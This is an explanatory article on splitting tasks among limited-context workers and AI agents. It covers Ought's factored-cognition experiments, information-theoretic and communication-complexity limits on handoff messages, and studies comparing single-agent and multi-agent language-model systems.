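# Information Loss and Coordination Overhead When Work Is Split Among Limited-Context Agents

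## What changes when work is split among agents who each see only part of it?

Decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks and combining their results into one answer. Law firms and software teams do this, but their members also talk to each other and learn most of what they need to know as they work. Since about 2018, researchers have studied a more restricted version, in which each worker sees only a small piece of the task and may know nothing about the rest. The workers can be people with a few minutes each or AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in a loop, calling tools such as web search and reading the results.

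A worker's context is everything it can see while doing its part of the work. This is a page on a screen for a person in one of these experiments, and a stretch of text for a language model. The text is measured in tokens, the units a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word. When two workers have different contexts and one knows something the other needs, one has to write a message and the other has to read it. Most of the trouble with splitting work starts with these messages.

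### Why anyone does it

The simplest reason to split work among agents is that it may not fit in one model's context window, the largest number of tokens a language model can take in at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, close to 800,000 words, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* has one of a million. A large company's code will still not fit in either, and long prompts are expensive because OpenAI, for example, doubles its input price for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens. In the manual for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic recommends using subagents for side tasks that would otherwise fill the main conversation with search results and logs that nobody will look at again. A subagent receives one piece of work from another agent and does it in its own context.

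Time limits human workers much as the context window limits models. In *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks*, by the nonprofit research group Ought, which ran early experiments on the subject, each worker has fifteen minutes and then leaves for good. Any one person has a finite number of hours, and Ought wanted a method whose answers would keep improving as someone paid for more hours. A worker can't build up much background in fifteen minutes. She can check whether two sentences imply a third, or find one way the first step of a plan could go wrong, but she cannot write a research paper.

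Splitting can also save time, because several workers can search at once. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's reasoning about the research system it described in June 2025, in which a lead agent plans and subagents search in parallel, each condensing what it reads in its own context window. But in October 2026 Anthropic told developers that using fewer subagents, and giving the main agent its context and tools gradually, can improve quality while reducing cost and delay.

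Ought's own motive was supervision. It uses the term factored cognition for solving a hard problem through many small contributions from workers who do not know the whole problem. In the thought experiment in Ought's *Factored Cognition*, you have fifteen minutes to answer a question and may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also gets fifteen minutes but thinks so fast that its answer reaches you at once. Your fifteen minutes can then draw on 25 hours of work, or 2,525 hours if each copy has 100 copies of its own. Ought wanted to know what such a tree of workers could and could not do.

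Presenting the project for Ought in May 2018, Andreas Stuhlmüller explained its relevance to AI safety. Developers who train a system only on results reward what it achieves without seeing how it decides. If people instead did their thinking in small explicit steps, with a record of what each person could see at each step, a model could learn to imitate those steps. A bad outcome could then arise only through a chain of steps that people had endorsed. Stuhlmüller called this far from a guarantee, and later narrowed the claim further. A neural network trained on a very large tree of workers would copy the tree's answers and skip its individual steps, so researchers would need another way to check the network's internal workings. The revised wording treats factored cognition as a research question about whether people can break complex thinking into fairly small pieces that are still meaningful.

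Ought deliberately kept sessions short and isolated so that no worker carried knowledge that was not in the record. For a company running subagents, by contrast, a worker's ignorance is an unwelcome side effect.

### Iteration and recursion

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes two basic ways to split work. Both start with a task x, a worker H who has fifteen minutes, and a limit of n calls to such workers.

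In iteration, workers follow one another. With three calls, Ought writes it as

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

which is easiest to read from the inside out. The first worker gets the task, the information that two calls remain, and a blank starting note. Her partial answer goes to a second worker, who also gets the task and the number 1. The third worker sees the second one's notes and a zero, and has to finish. Up to 45 minutes of thought have gone into the answer, but the person who gives it knows only what fitted into the notes. The notes also eat into the session. A worker who spends four minutes reading and four minutes writing has seven left to think.

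In recursion, a worker asks subquestions, and the workers who answer them may ask subquestions too. Each worker sees a workspace, which is a page with a question, the subquestions asked so far with their answers, and room for a reply. The root question and all the subquestions beneath it form the decomposition tree. The tree could otherwise grow without limit, so each workspace has a budget of calls. A worker who asks a subquestion sets the most calls it may use from her budget, and when the answer comes back, the system deducts only the calls the subquestion used. If she has ten calls and allows four for a subquestion that uses one, she has nine left. She has to guess how hard each subquestion will be before anyone has looked at it.

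In theory, subquestions return their answers instantly, but real people take time to answer them. If the top worker's fifteen minutes kept running while others worked, the whole tree would have to finish within her session. Ought considered three solutions. The first stops her clock, but this gives her extra time to think, which breaks the rule that sessions are short. The second has her write a small program in advance to combine the answers, which restricts what she can do with them. The third, which Ought preferred, stops the clock and brings in a new person whenever an answer arrives. The new person has only what is written in the workspace, so anything the previous person didn't write down is lost. Recursion with real people therefore includes iteration within every workspace, and it loses context both between workspaces and between successive workers in the same workspace.

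Software agents now routinely delegate work recursively. According to Anthropic, when the main agent in Claude Code delegates a task, it writes a message summarizing it. The subagent starts with that message, its own instructions, and usually the project's standing instruction files and a snapshot of the code's state. It does not see the conversation so far or the files the main agent has already read, and it sends back only a summary. Subagents can start their own subagents, down to three layers, and by default 20 can run at once. One exception is a fork, which inherits its parent's entire conversation. A fork is cheaper than a fresh subagent when the task needs the same background, because the system reuses text it has already processed. Two built-in subagents, one for searching code and one for planning, start without the project's instruction files to stay fast and cheap.

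### One multiplication, four workspaces

Ought illustrates recursion with the question "What is 351 * 5019?" The root worker splits 351 into 300, 50 and 1. She asks for 300 * 5019 and 50 * 5019, sees without asking that 1 * 5019 is 5019, and then asks someone to add the three numbers.

| Workspace | What its worker sees | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 351 × 5019, then each subquestion with its answer | 1,761,669 |
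| First subquestion | 300 × 5019 | 1,505,700 |
| Second subquestion | 50 × 5019 | 250,950 |
| Third subquestion | 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019 | 1,761,669 |

That makes four workspaces, or more if any of the three helpers asks its own subquestions, as the rules allow. One person working alone needs a single page to do the same arithmetic, writing down the three partial products and adding them up. Everything else in the table is overhead from splitting the work, and it falls into four categories.

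The easiest change to count is the extra calls or hours. One multiplication now takes four workspaces instead of one. If Ought's preferred fix for the clock is used, a new person takes over the root workspace after each answer, so the root alone takes four people and the whole multiplication takes seven. Two helpers can compute the products in parallel, which recovers a little of the time, but the addition has to wait for both.

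Splitting work also creates redundancy, because more than one worker may read the same information or do the same work. The number 5019 appears in all four workspaces. Rereading four digits takes almost no effort, but if they were a fifty-page contract, four people would each have to read fifty pages. To avoid repeated work, Ought suggested a cache that saves every answer and reuses it whenever the same question comes up. A simple cache catches only exact repeats, so a request for 5019 × 300 would start a new worker even if the same question had already been answered in different words. Ought left recognizing such matches to later automation.

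Arithmetic is an easy example partly because splitting it loses little context. "300 × 5019" is a complete question, and its worker does not need to know that 351 was ever involved. But the worker who does the addition cannot check her inputs. If the first helper had swapped two digits and replied 1,505,070, she would have added the wrong number, and a rough check by the root worker (300 times 5,000 is 1.5 million) would have missed the error too. Ought's other examples lose more context. A worker who has to report the size of a football field does not know what unit the asker needs. A worker who has to explain why the hero of a novel crashed the car needs the novel, which does not fit into a question. Ought addressed this problem with pointers, short references to data that a worker can pass on without reading it.

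Finally, writing the subquestions takes effort. To multiply by 351, someone has to see that it splits usefully into 300, 50 and 1, and phrase each piece so that it makes sense to a worker without the wider context. Schoolchildren learn a rule for splitting multiplication, but most tasks have no such rule. In a talk for Ought, Stuhlmüller proposed deciding whether one sentence contradicts another through many tiny steps that rely little on the workers' own intuitions about language. He judged that getting this decomposition right would be substantially harder than the original task.

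### Five ways to arrange language-model agents

Ought's tree is one of several ways to arrange agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares five, and its names for them have become a convenient vocabulary. It describes any system by its agents, who may send messages to whom, and a policy for combining results. In some systems, an agent called an orchestrator splits the task, assigns the pieces and combines the results. In the table, n is the number of agents, k the most steps each may take, r the number of rounds an orchestrator runs, d the number of debate rounds and p the number of rounds in which workers message each other. The last column gives the formula's value for three agents with ten steps each, two rounds of orchestration or debate, and one round of messages between workers.

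| Arrangement | Who talks to whom | Model calls, roughly | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Nobody; one agent does everything in sequence | k | 10 |
| Independent | Each agent reports to an aggregator at the end | n × k | 30 |
| Centralized | The orchestrator talks to each worker; workers do not talk to each other | r × n × k | 60 |
| Decentralized | Every agent talks to every other, until they agree | d × n × k | 60 |
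| Hybrid | As in centralized, plus some messages between workers | (r + p) × n × k | 90 |

These are orders of growth, so a hybrid team will not always use nine times as much, as it does in the example. To keep the comparison fair, Kim and colleagues gave each team member fewer steps and the single agent more, so the totals matched.

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a short account of the same study, describes independent agents as working in parallel on subtasks without communicating. The aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so the study's results for independent agents are weak evidence about systems in which several agents answer the same question and the majority wins.

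Recursion in Ought's sense repeats the centralized arrangement at each level of the tree. Two workers who answer neighbouring subquestions never communicate directly, so anything one finds that the other could use has to go up through the asker and down again. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a code review in which the security subagent finds a flaw that changes what the architecture subagent should conclude. The orchestrator has to notice the connection and pass it on, and Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear after several such handoffs.

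Iteration is not one of the five. The closest to it is a single agent working on a long job. In the setup that Kim and colleagues used, the system appends every action and its result to an agent's history and truncates the history once it exceeds the token limit. So a single agent can also lose context, though not through messages.

Kim and colleagues also quantify two of the four costs. They define coordination overhead as (T<sub>team</sub> − T<sub>single</sub>) / T<sub>single</sub>, where T is the number of turns taken. A team that needs 30 turns where one agent needs 10 has an overhead of 200%. The measure counts every extra turn, including turns that agents spend on the task itself rather than on explaining things to each other. The paper defines redundancy in one place as the average similarity of the agents' outputs, computed from numerical representations of the text, and in another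 as the share of subtasks that more than one agent performed. The two definitions can give different results, so if two agents read entirely different documents and write nearly the same paragraph, their redundancy would be high on the first definition and zero on the second.

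## What is lost when context has to fit into a short message?

Suppose a worker reads a fifty-page contract and writes three sentences about it for a colleague, who has to decide whether the client may cancel. The colleague can't learn more about the contract than those sentences contain. The data processing inequality in information theory is the exact form of this limit, which applies to any message. How much a particular message loses, though, depends heavily on the question its reader has to answer.

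### Why a message cannot add information

Call the correct answer Y, the full context C and the message M. Mutual information, written I(Y; C), is the average number of bits by which reading C reduces a reader's uncertainty about Y. One bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds. The writer of the message sees C and nothing else that bears on Y, so a reader who already has C gains nothing from M. In symbols, I(Y; M | C) = 0. Now add up what C and M together reveal about Y, once starting with C and once starting with M:

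I(Y; C, M) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; M | C) = I(Y; C)

I(Y; C, M) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M)

The two totals are the same quantity, and information is never negative, so

I(Y; C) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M) ≥ I(Y; M)

The term I(Y; C | M) is the loss, which is how much someone who has read the message could still learn about Y from the text. It is zero if the message keeps everything relevant to Y, however short the message is.

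Suppose a text records two fair coin tosses, and a reader needs to know whether they matched. A message that reports only the first toss keeps half of the text's information but doesn't help answer the question, because the odds of a match are still even. The one-word message "different" answers it fully, but its writer had to know what the reader would ask. If the reader instead needed to know whether the second coin landed heads, "different" would not help.

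Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express the inequality in terms of error rates. An agent that has C can always write M itself and then answer as the best possible reader of M would, which gives it the same error rate as that reader. The lowest error rate achievable from C is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable from M.

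The argument applies only to messages made from C. A subagent that runs its own web searches returns information that the main agent never had, and its report can easily be more useful than the main agent's context. In that case, the inequality relates the report to everything the subagent read.

### When a reader does better with an extract

The lowest achievable error rate assumes a reader who can use all the information available, which real readers can't do. For example, an encrypted letter contains, in principle, as much information as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode it, but for everyone else, decoding it creates information they can use.

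Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built a measure around this point. It starts from a set V of prediction methods that the reader is able to run. H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any method in V achieves when predicting Y from X, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the method gave to the right answer. H<sub>V</sub>(Y | ∅) is the same thing without X. The usable information is the difference:

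I<sub>V</sub>(X → Y) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y | ∅) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, V-information is ordinary mutual information, and the data processing inequality holds, so processing a message cannot increase it. If V is limited, processing can increase it. For example, decrypting a letter raises its V-information from about zero.

In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) had small models summarize long documents for a given question and larger models answer from the summaries. On a set of synthetic patient records, answers based on summaries by models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were four percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's answers from the full records. On financial filings, the same arrangement reached 97% of GPT-4o's accuracy, so the summaries lost a little there. The size of the summarizer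 mattered more than the size of the answering model. On the patient records, enlarging the summarizer from about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters improved accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the answering model from 70 billion to 405 billion improved it by only 12%. Of the faulty summaries, 36% contained a wrong answer, 33% contained no answer, and 30% contained an answer but left out necessary details.

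The strongest current models are much less easily distracted than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. In *VELD-QA* (2026), a test on long documents, models answered questions either from exactly the right pages or from three pages that a search system picked. When the three included all the right ones, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the right pages alone. When a right page was missing, they scored 35 to 39 points lower. For these models, leaving out a necessary page lowered scores roughly ten times as much as including unnecessary ones. Google's older Gemini 2.5 models lost 20 to 26 points even with every right page present, mostly because they cited the correct page but read the wrong value from it. *DocScope* (2026) found a similar gap between models, with the right pages raising scores by 11.6 points for Qwen3-VL-235B, an open-weight model, and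 by 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Inputs longer than three pages can do more harm. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports a median drop of 10.4 points across 26 models when the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. But length may not be the main cause. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) compared inputs of equal length over 126,473 trials on five models. Neutral filler did little harm, but one sentence giving a competing value for the requested item made the loss 9 to 110 times as large. If that holds for larger models, a good extract helps mainly by removing contradictory statements, and its writer has to know which of them is right.

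Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, show that beyond some length, splitting a text among a team of models must work better than giving it all to one model, provided that the single model's loss grows faster than in proportion to the text's length and the team's loss per fixed-size piece is bounded. In their experiments, on GPT-4o and models of its generation, weaker models working on pieces often beat a stronger model reading everything at once. If the single model's loss grows more slowly, the text has to be longer before the team does better.

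### How long the message has to be

Even workers that make no mistakes can lose necessary information if the pieces of a task depend on each other. Xu and colleagues use the example of finding the second-smallest number in a list. Suppose one worker has 3, 9 and 14, and another has 5, 7 and 20. If each reports its second-smallest number, the coordinator receives 9 and 7 and can't recover the correct answer, 5. If each reports its two smallest numbers, the coordinator receives 3, 9, 5 and 7, and can find it. The slightly longer message solves the problem, but only if whoever wrote the instructions anticipated it.

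How long the message has to be depends on the question. Suppose two auditors each hold 1,000 invoices from the same company, none for more than a million dollars. If they want to know how much the company paid in total, the first auditor can add up her half and send one number, which is at most a billion and fits into 30 bits. If they only want to know whether the total is odd or even, one bit is enough. But if they want to know whether any invoice appears in both piles, the message has to grow with the number of invoices, even though the answer is just yes or no.

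Communication complexity is the branch of computer science that studies how many bits two parties must exchange when each holds part of the input. Its standard hard problem is disjointness, which asks whether two sets have no element in common. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) give a short proof for the case where the first party sends one message and the second must answer. Suppose two auditors each hold a pile of invoices, and there are n possible invoice numbers. The first auditor's pile may contain any combination of them, so there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible piles. If she sends only n − 1 bits, there are 2<sup>n−1</sup> possible messages, so at least two different piles must lead to the same message. Some invoice, say number 17, is in one of those piles but not the other. If the second auditor holds only invoice 17, her pile overlaps with one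 of the two piles and not the other, but she receives the same message in both cases and will answer wrongly in one of them.

Even if the auditors make random choices, accept some errors and talk back and forth, the number of bits they must exchange still grows in proportion to n in the worst case. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger and, separately, Razborov proved this in the early 1990s (recounted in Hunter, Milojević and colleagues, 2026, *Communication Complexity of Disjointness under Product Distributions*).

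Real piles contain far fewer invoices than there are possible invoice numbers. *On the communication complexity of sparse set disjointness and exists-equal problems* (Sağlam and Tardos, 2013) covers this version, in which each side has k items out of m possible. An exact answer takes on the order of k × log<sub>2</sub>(2m/k) bits. With 1,000 invoices and a million possible numbers, that is about 11,000 bits, compared with 30 for the total.

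Conversation helps if the auditors tolerate a small chance of error. In a protocol by Håstad and Wigderson, they share a long list of random sets in advance. The first auditor names a set that contains all her invoices, and the second crosses out every invoice of his that lies outside it. If the piles have nothing in common, this removes about half of his. They then swap roles and continue until one pile is empty, or until the piles stop shrinking as expected, in which case they conclude that the piles overlap. The protocol takes a number of bits proportional to k, regardless of how many invoice numbers are possible. This is shorter, but for large enough piles it is still hundreds of times longer than a total would be, and the ratio grows with the size of the piles.

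These are worst cases. Hunter and colleagues give a new, shorter proof that about √n bits are enough if the two sets come from independent random draws and the answer only has to be right for most draws. Independence makes the problem easier partly because two large random sets almost certainly overlap, so the agents can answer without checking. The bound rises as one set reveals more about the other. Two halves of one company's accounts, or of one document, are rarely independent, so an agent that splits such a text can't count on needing only about √n bits.

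*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) derives similar results for idealized language models. Each agent holds an equal share of the input and sends one token at a time.

| Task | Example | Communication needed | Time saved by adding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Find the one entry that matches a name | The same however many agents there are | None |
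| State tracking | Decide whether a long string has an odd number of 1s | Grows with the number of agents | Nearly proportional to the number of agents, up to a point |
| Reasoning over several hops | "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" | Grows with the number of hops | None in the worst case |

Questions that involve several hops, or linked facts, require more communication because the agent that knows who George's friend is may not know that friend's boss, and must pass the name on before anyone can look up the next fact. Experiments with Llama-3.3-70B mostly matched the theory. Agents that passed intermediate answers along generally did better than agents that each read everything and voted, and their lead grew with the number of hops. At four hops, the fewest tested, voting sometimes did better, probably because each extra round of messages added another chance of error.

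### Judging a film review one step at a time

In January 2020 Ought published an experiment on what people can judge from small extracts. Participants judged whether claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews were true, without reading the reviews. For each review, an expert on Ought's staff read the whole text and wrote a claim whose chance of being true was either 90% or more, or 10% or less. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true. A second expert read the same review and added rebuttals, which had to be quotations.

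Each argument had three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the claim rested on several subclaims, each with its own quotations. Some judges decided how well the subclaims supported the claim, and others decided how well the quotations supported each subclaim. At least four people judged each step. Judges saw one step at a time, with about 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of rebuttal, taken from reviews of up to 5,000 characters. Each judge gave a probability that the claim or subclaim was true.

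To combine these probabilities, Ought first took a chosen percentile of the judgments on each step, so that a low percentile gave weight to the most sceptical judges. It then accepted a claim only if every step in its tree was above a chosen threshold, so one weak step was enough to reject the argument. The analysis covers 49 trees (24 with true claims and 25 with false ones) and 2,722 judgments. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that judges accepted.

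| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to judge | 49 | 49 | 207 |
| Judgments | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |

The perfect precision at depth 0 means little because the procedure accepted only two claims. Judges who saw only the claim were guessing. Their median probability was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they were right on 20 of 51. Showing them quotations clearly helped. Splitting the argument further is harder to defend on these numbers, since it took more than four times as many steps and judgments to get 34 claims right instead of 33. The published results for depths 0 and 1 cover 51 trees, including two that Ought excluded at depth 2. Ought did not claim a significant difference between depths 1 and 2.

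Several features of the experiment also favoured depth 2. The staff who wrote the claims had instructions to choose ones that a depth-2 tree would support best. Judges assessing the step from subclaims to claim could see up to 400 characters of subclaims, twice the allowance for quotations at depth 1. Ought also chose the percentile and threshold separately for each depth, after seeing the data, to get the highest recall with precision above 80%. At depth 2, the best fit was the 1st percentile with a threshold of 23%, so in practice one very doubtful judge could get a claim rejected. Using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50% instead gives an accuracy of 59% and a precision of 60%. With the median and a threshold of 75%, accuracy is 55%, little better than calling every claim false.

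The results shift this much because judges who read the same few lines gave very different probabilities. They also tended to believe what they read, so the average judgment on most steps was above 50% even when the claim was false. The judges unanimously accepted some true claims but never unanimously rejected a false one.

### The high-school activists

One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". Its author supported it with two quotations from Ebert's review, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". The claim looks plausible from those quotations alone, but the full review shows that Ebert means immature people in their twenties, one of whom has finished college.

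In such cases, as Ought describes them, the claim is more than 60% likely to be true given the quotation alone, but less than 10% likely given the full review as well. The odds go from at least 3 to 2 in favour to at least 9 to 1 against, so the rest of the review has to shift them by a factor of more than 13. If that evidence were a set of independent hints that each halved the odds, the rebuttal would need four of them. The hints were scattered over the review, and the second expert could find no 200-character quotation that corrected the impression. In some other cases, a passage of about 300 characters would have been enough.

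Length was only part of the problem. The explanation "They are adults, and one has a college degree" takes fewer than fifty characters, but the rules allowed the expert only to quote, not to explain. If explanations were allowed, a judge who hasn't read the review couldn't check them, so Ought proposed that each rebuttal should be a claim of its own, with supporting quotations and its own rebuttal.

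Evidence is even harder to quote when it is something the text leaves out. Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading, and the judges accepted the step from there to the claim. The reviewer actually valued the film's artistic treatment of history, but no sentence in the review says that the reviewer was not thinking of politics, so the second expert had nothing to quote.

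True claims could fail in a similar way. A critic may show that a film is good, or avant-garde, through two paragraphs of description without stating it in any one sentence. A few short quotations from those paragraphs can't show the same thing.

Ought examined each error at depth 2 to find its causes, using the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold. That setting let through nine false claims, compared with one in the table above, and rejected twelve true ones. An error could have several causes.

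| Cause | Errors affected | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **False claims accepted** | **9** | |
| Judges overlooked that key evidence was missing | 8 | Rebuttals in the form of claims; better training for judges |
| A single step was too complex | 8 | Simpler steps in larger trees; more practice and feedback |
| Evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 | Rebuttals in the form of claims; training on figurative language |
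| The claim was not clearly false | 3 | Several people review each claim first |
| The rebuttal was badly chosen | 2 | Checks on rebuttals |
| **True claims rejected** | **12** | |
| Evidence was indirect and did not fit a small tree | 6 | Deeper trees |
| The claim was not clearly true | 5 | Several people review each claim first |
| The tree gave unclear evidence | 3 | Checks on trees |
| The claim was poorly defined | 3 | Checks on trees |
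| The subclaims were too specific | 3 | Checks on trees |

Ought had not yet tried any of these remedies. Mistakes by the staff who wrote the claims and trees contributed to eight of the twelve rejections, and more careful preparation might prevent those. Deeper trees are riskier because each added step gives judges another chance to reject a true claim. If judges accept a sound step 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they accept a sound four-step argument 66% of the time and a sound twenty-step argument 12% of the time.

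## How much longer did people take when they worked in pieces?

Ought's film-review experiment measured how often people who saw a few lines at a time reached the right verdict, but not how long one person would have needed to read the review and decide. Ought's figures on time come from earlier work in the autumn of 2018, when volunteers tried two ways of working in pieces, a tree of subquestions and a chain of handoffs.

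Ought (2018) reported in July that its staff had so far tested the method only informally, with one person playing every role. Someone who answers her own subquestion remembers why she asked it, so she has context that an isolated worker would lack. Ought wanted to know how much harder the work becomes when workers are isolated, and planned a cheap trial with about five people and a human manager handing out the workspaces. Managing was harder than Ought expected, so the team wrote a scheduler that assigns people to questions, keeps two people from getting the same workspace, and makes sure subquestions are answered before their parent questions.

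### Reading questions, ninety seconds at a time

With the scheduler in place, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions, about one a week, on Mosaic, its web app for trees of questions. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that works on AI safety) and similar places. They spent about 50 hours in total, including time discussing strategy. Six sessions used reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, and six had a time limit, generally 90 seconds per workspace.

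Ought reported that a question one person can answer in 5 to 10 minutes took at least 1 to 2 hours when a team worked on it in pieces. Comparing matching ends of these ranges gives a factor of 12, and comparing opposite ends gives 6 or 24. The team needed 40 to 80 workspaces, and one person could answer the question in the time taken by three to seven.

The factor of 12 is uncertain. The teams had only an hour and solved only a few of the questions they attempted, so the 1 to 2 hours must be partly an estimate of what the unfinished ones would have needed. Ought also doesn't specify whether it means hours of labour or elapsed hours. The sessions suggest labour, because participants worked on five questions in the second one, and an hour from 7 to 10 people comes to at most 1.4 to 2 hours of labour per question. If Ought meant elapsed hours for a whole team working on one question, the real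 factor is several times larger.

It is also hard to tell where the extra time went. A team has to split the question, write the subquestions, and read the answers, and its members have to work without knowing what the others know. In July, Ought had proposed a trial comparing isolated workers with one person doing the entire breakdown alone, which would have separated the time added by breaking down the question from the time added by isolation. The published figure compares teams with ordinary reading, so it includes both.

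Inexperience probably accounts for some of it. Ought concluded early on that it needed the same people to keep coming back, because splitting questions is a skill they had to learn. The group also lacked settled habits. For example, participants never agreed on whether a worker with no good use for her remaining time should use it anyway or hand it back. They wrote proposed norms in a shared document but did not follow them consistently. Ought was confident that with more practice and more time per question they could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably. It called the sessions exploratory and suspected that they had not yet reached the hardest part of factored cognition.

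### Limiting characters instead of seconds

The ninety-second limit forced people to split the work, but it also made them frantic, and Ought thought the rush might be making the problem unnecessarily hard. A time limit restricts both how much a worker can take in and how long she can think about it, but factored cognition only requires limiting how much she takes in.

Ought therefore became more optimistic about a bandwidth limit, a cap on how much text may enter or leave a workspace. Its example was 400 characters, about 70 words, which takes perhaps twenty seconds to read. SAT passages at the time ran to 500 words or more, so a worker under this limit could take as long as she liked and still never see the whole passage. Ought used bandwidth limits in its later work, including the film-review experiment. In the 2019 reading experiments, a judge could read at most 650 characters.

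A character limit doesn't shorten the work, however, and the sessions lasted an hour. Ought therefore used an oracle, a participant with full background information and an unlimited budget. Everyone expects isolated workers to be able to handle many of the subquestions in a tree, such as finding the sentence that mentions a date, so researchers learn little from watching eight people do this in 90-second turns. The oracle reads the whole passage and answers these questions, so the isolated participants can spend their hour on the subquestions they might fail to answer.

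Oracles make the experiments practical, but when an oracle replaces half the tree, nobody knows how long people would have taken on that half, so the total hours can't be compared with a solo reader's. The method also depends on choosing the right subquestions to skip. If a subquestion looks routine but a person working on it in isolation would have gotten it wrong, the oracle's correct answer hides that failure.

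Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) suggests letting an opponent choose which parts of the tree to expand, with the opponent winning if it finds a place where decomposition fails. By then Ought had concluded that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree. In March 2019 it stopped asking participants to produce answers in pieces and had them judge other people's answers in pieces instead, though those trees grew large too.

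### Programming in ten-minute turns

In Relay, the other 2018 experiment, participants worked one after another instead of in a tree. Each worked on a programming puzzle for ten minutes and then left for good, and the next took over a shared notes document and code editor. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website that automatically checks answers to mathematical problems requiring some insight and a short program. One of the simpler puzzles is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

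Ninety-eight people signed up for Relay. They made 281 ten-minute attempts on 40 puzzles, about 47 hours of work, and solved four. Most of those hours went into puzzles that nobody finished, so the average of nearly 12 hours per solved puzzle means very little. Each puzzle got an average of seven attempts, or 70 minutes. Ben Goldhaber, who ran Relay, estimated that a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Many puzzles therefore got no more time than one person might have used, and 15 of the 40 had fewer than five attempts, or 40 minutes at most.

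The time spent on an unfinished puzzle is only a minimum for what the relay would have needed. The longest chain ran for 41 turns, nearly seven hours, without reaching an answer. If that puzzle was within Goldhaber's range, the relay had already taken more than four times as long as one person would need. A single wrong line of code was still there when the last player took over, and ten minutes was too short to find it in a program of that size. Another chain, with 13 attempts, counted as unsolved although its answer was off by only one part in a hundred million. In contrast, players on a puzzle called Prize Strings built quickly on each other's work and had the answer in three turns.

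Ought listed several reasons for caution. Skill at these puzzles varied widely, and some participants could not have solved them alone even with unlimited time, so a chain's failure may not have been caused by splitting the work. Players were mostly strangers and could not rely on earlier code, which sometimes had bugs. Newcomers tried to make as much progress as they could in their ten minutes, but the group would have done better if they had made a small contribution and left things tidier for the next person. People usually needed several attempts to learn this. Ought later moved to fixed teams to deal with these problems.

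Relay also had no control group of comparable people solving the same puzzles alone. Ought's staff only estimated the solo times, so four solved out of 40 can't be turned into a slowdown factor. The result suggests that inexperienced strangers are probably less efficient in ten-minute turns than alone, and Goldhaber claimed little more than that. Turn length must matter too. Buck Shlegeris, who had proposed the game, guessed that ten-second turns would be hopeless and two-week turns fairly easy, but Ought didn't vary the length.

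### What happens when the same person does all the pieces

Controlled comparisons exist for much simpler tasks. Researchers who study crowdsourcing, in which companies hire many people online for small jobs, call the pieces microtasks and the undivided job a macrotask. In *Break It Down* (2015), Cheng, Teevan and colleagues had 110 paid participants do the same kind of task both whole and in pieces.

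| Task | Participants | Done whole | Done in pieces | Effect of splitting on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 42 | Add up ten prices on a receipt | Add one price at a time to a running total | Longer |
| Sorting | 28 | Drag seven lines of numbers into order | Compare two lines at a time | Longer |
| Transcription | 40 | Type out 30 seconds of audio | Type out five short clips | No significant difference |

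Adding up the receipt as a single task took about 55 seconds. Cheng and colleagues write that the split version took about 42 seconds longer, but the coefficient in their statistical model is 19 seconds, so splitting added somewhere between a third and three quarters to the time. Part of the increase came from having to type a new running total after every price. Splitting did not slow transcription, probably because participants with the full clip already split the work themselves, stopping and starting the audio about five times.

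Participants made fewer errors on all three tasks when they worked in pieces, 77% preferred working that way, and they rated it as less demanding on a standard questionnaire. Cheng and colleagues suggest that writing down intermediate results replaced some of the mental work. Interruptions slowed people down on the whole receipt and seemed to affect the split tasks less, though the evidence for that difference is weak.

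Mosaic's factor of 12 is much larger, but it measures something different. In the crowdsourcing study, one person did all the pieces of a task in sequence, so no context had to pass between people. The researchers had also worked out the split beforehand, so the added time came only from the extra steps. Mosaic's participants had to devise the split themselves, explain it to people unfamiliar with the question, and then work with whatever came back. Those burdens may not explain the whole gap between 1.5 and 12, because reading questions are also much harder to split up than receipts. Cheng and colleagues note that many complex tasks have no obvious structure to split along.

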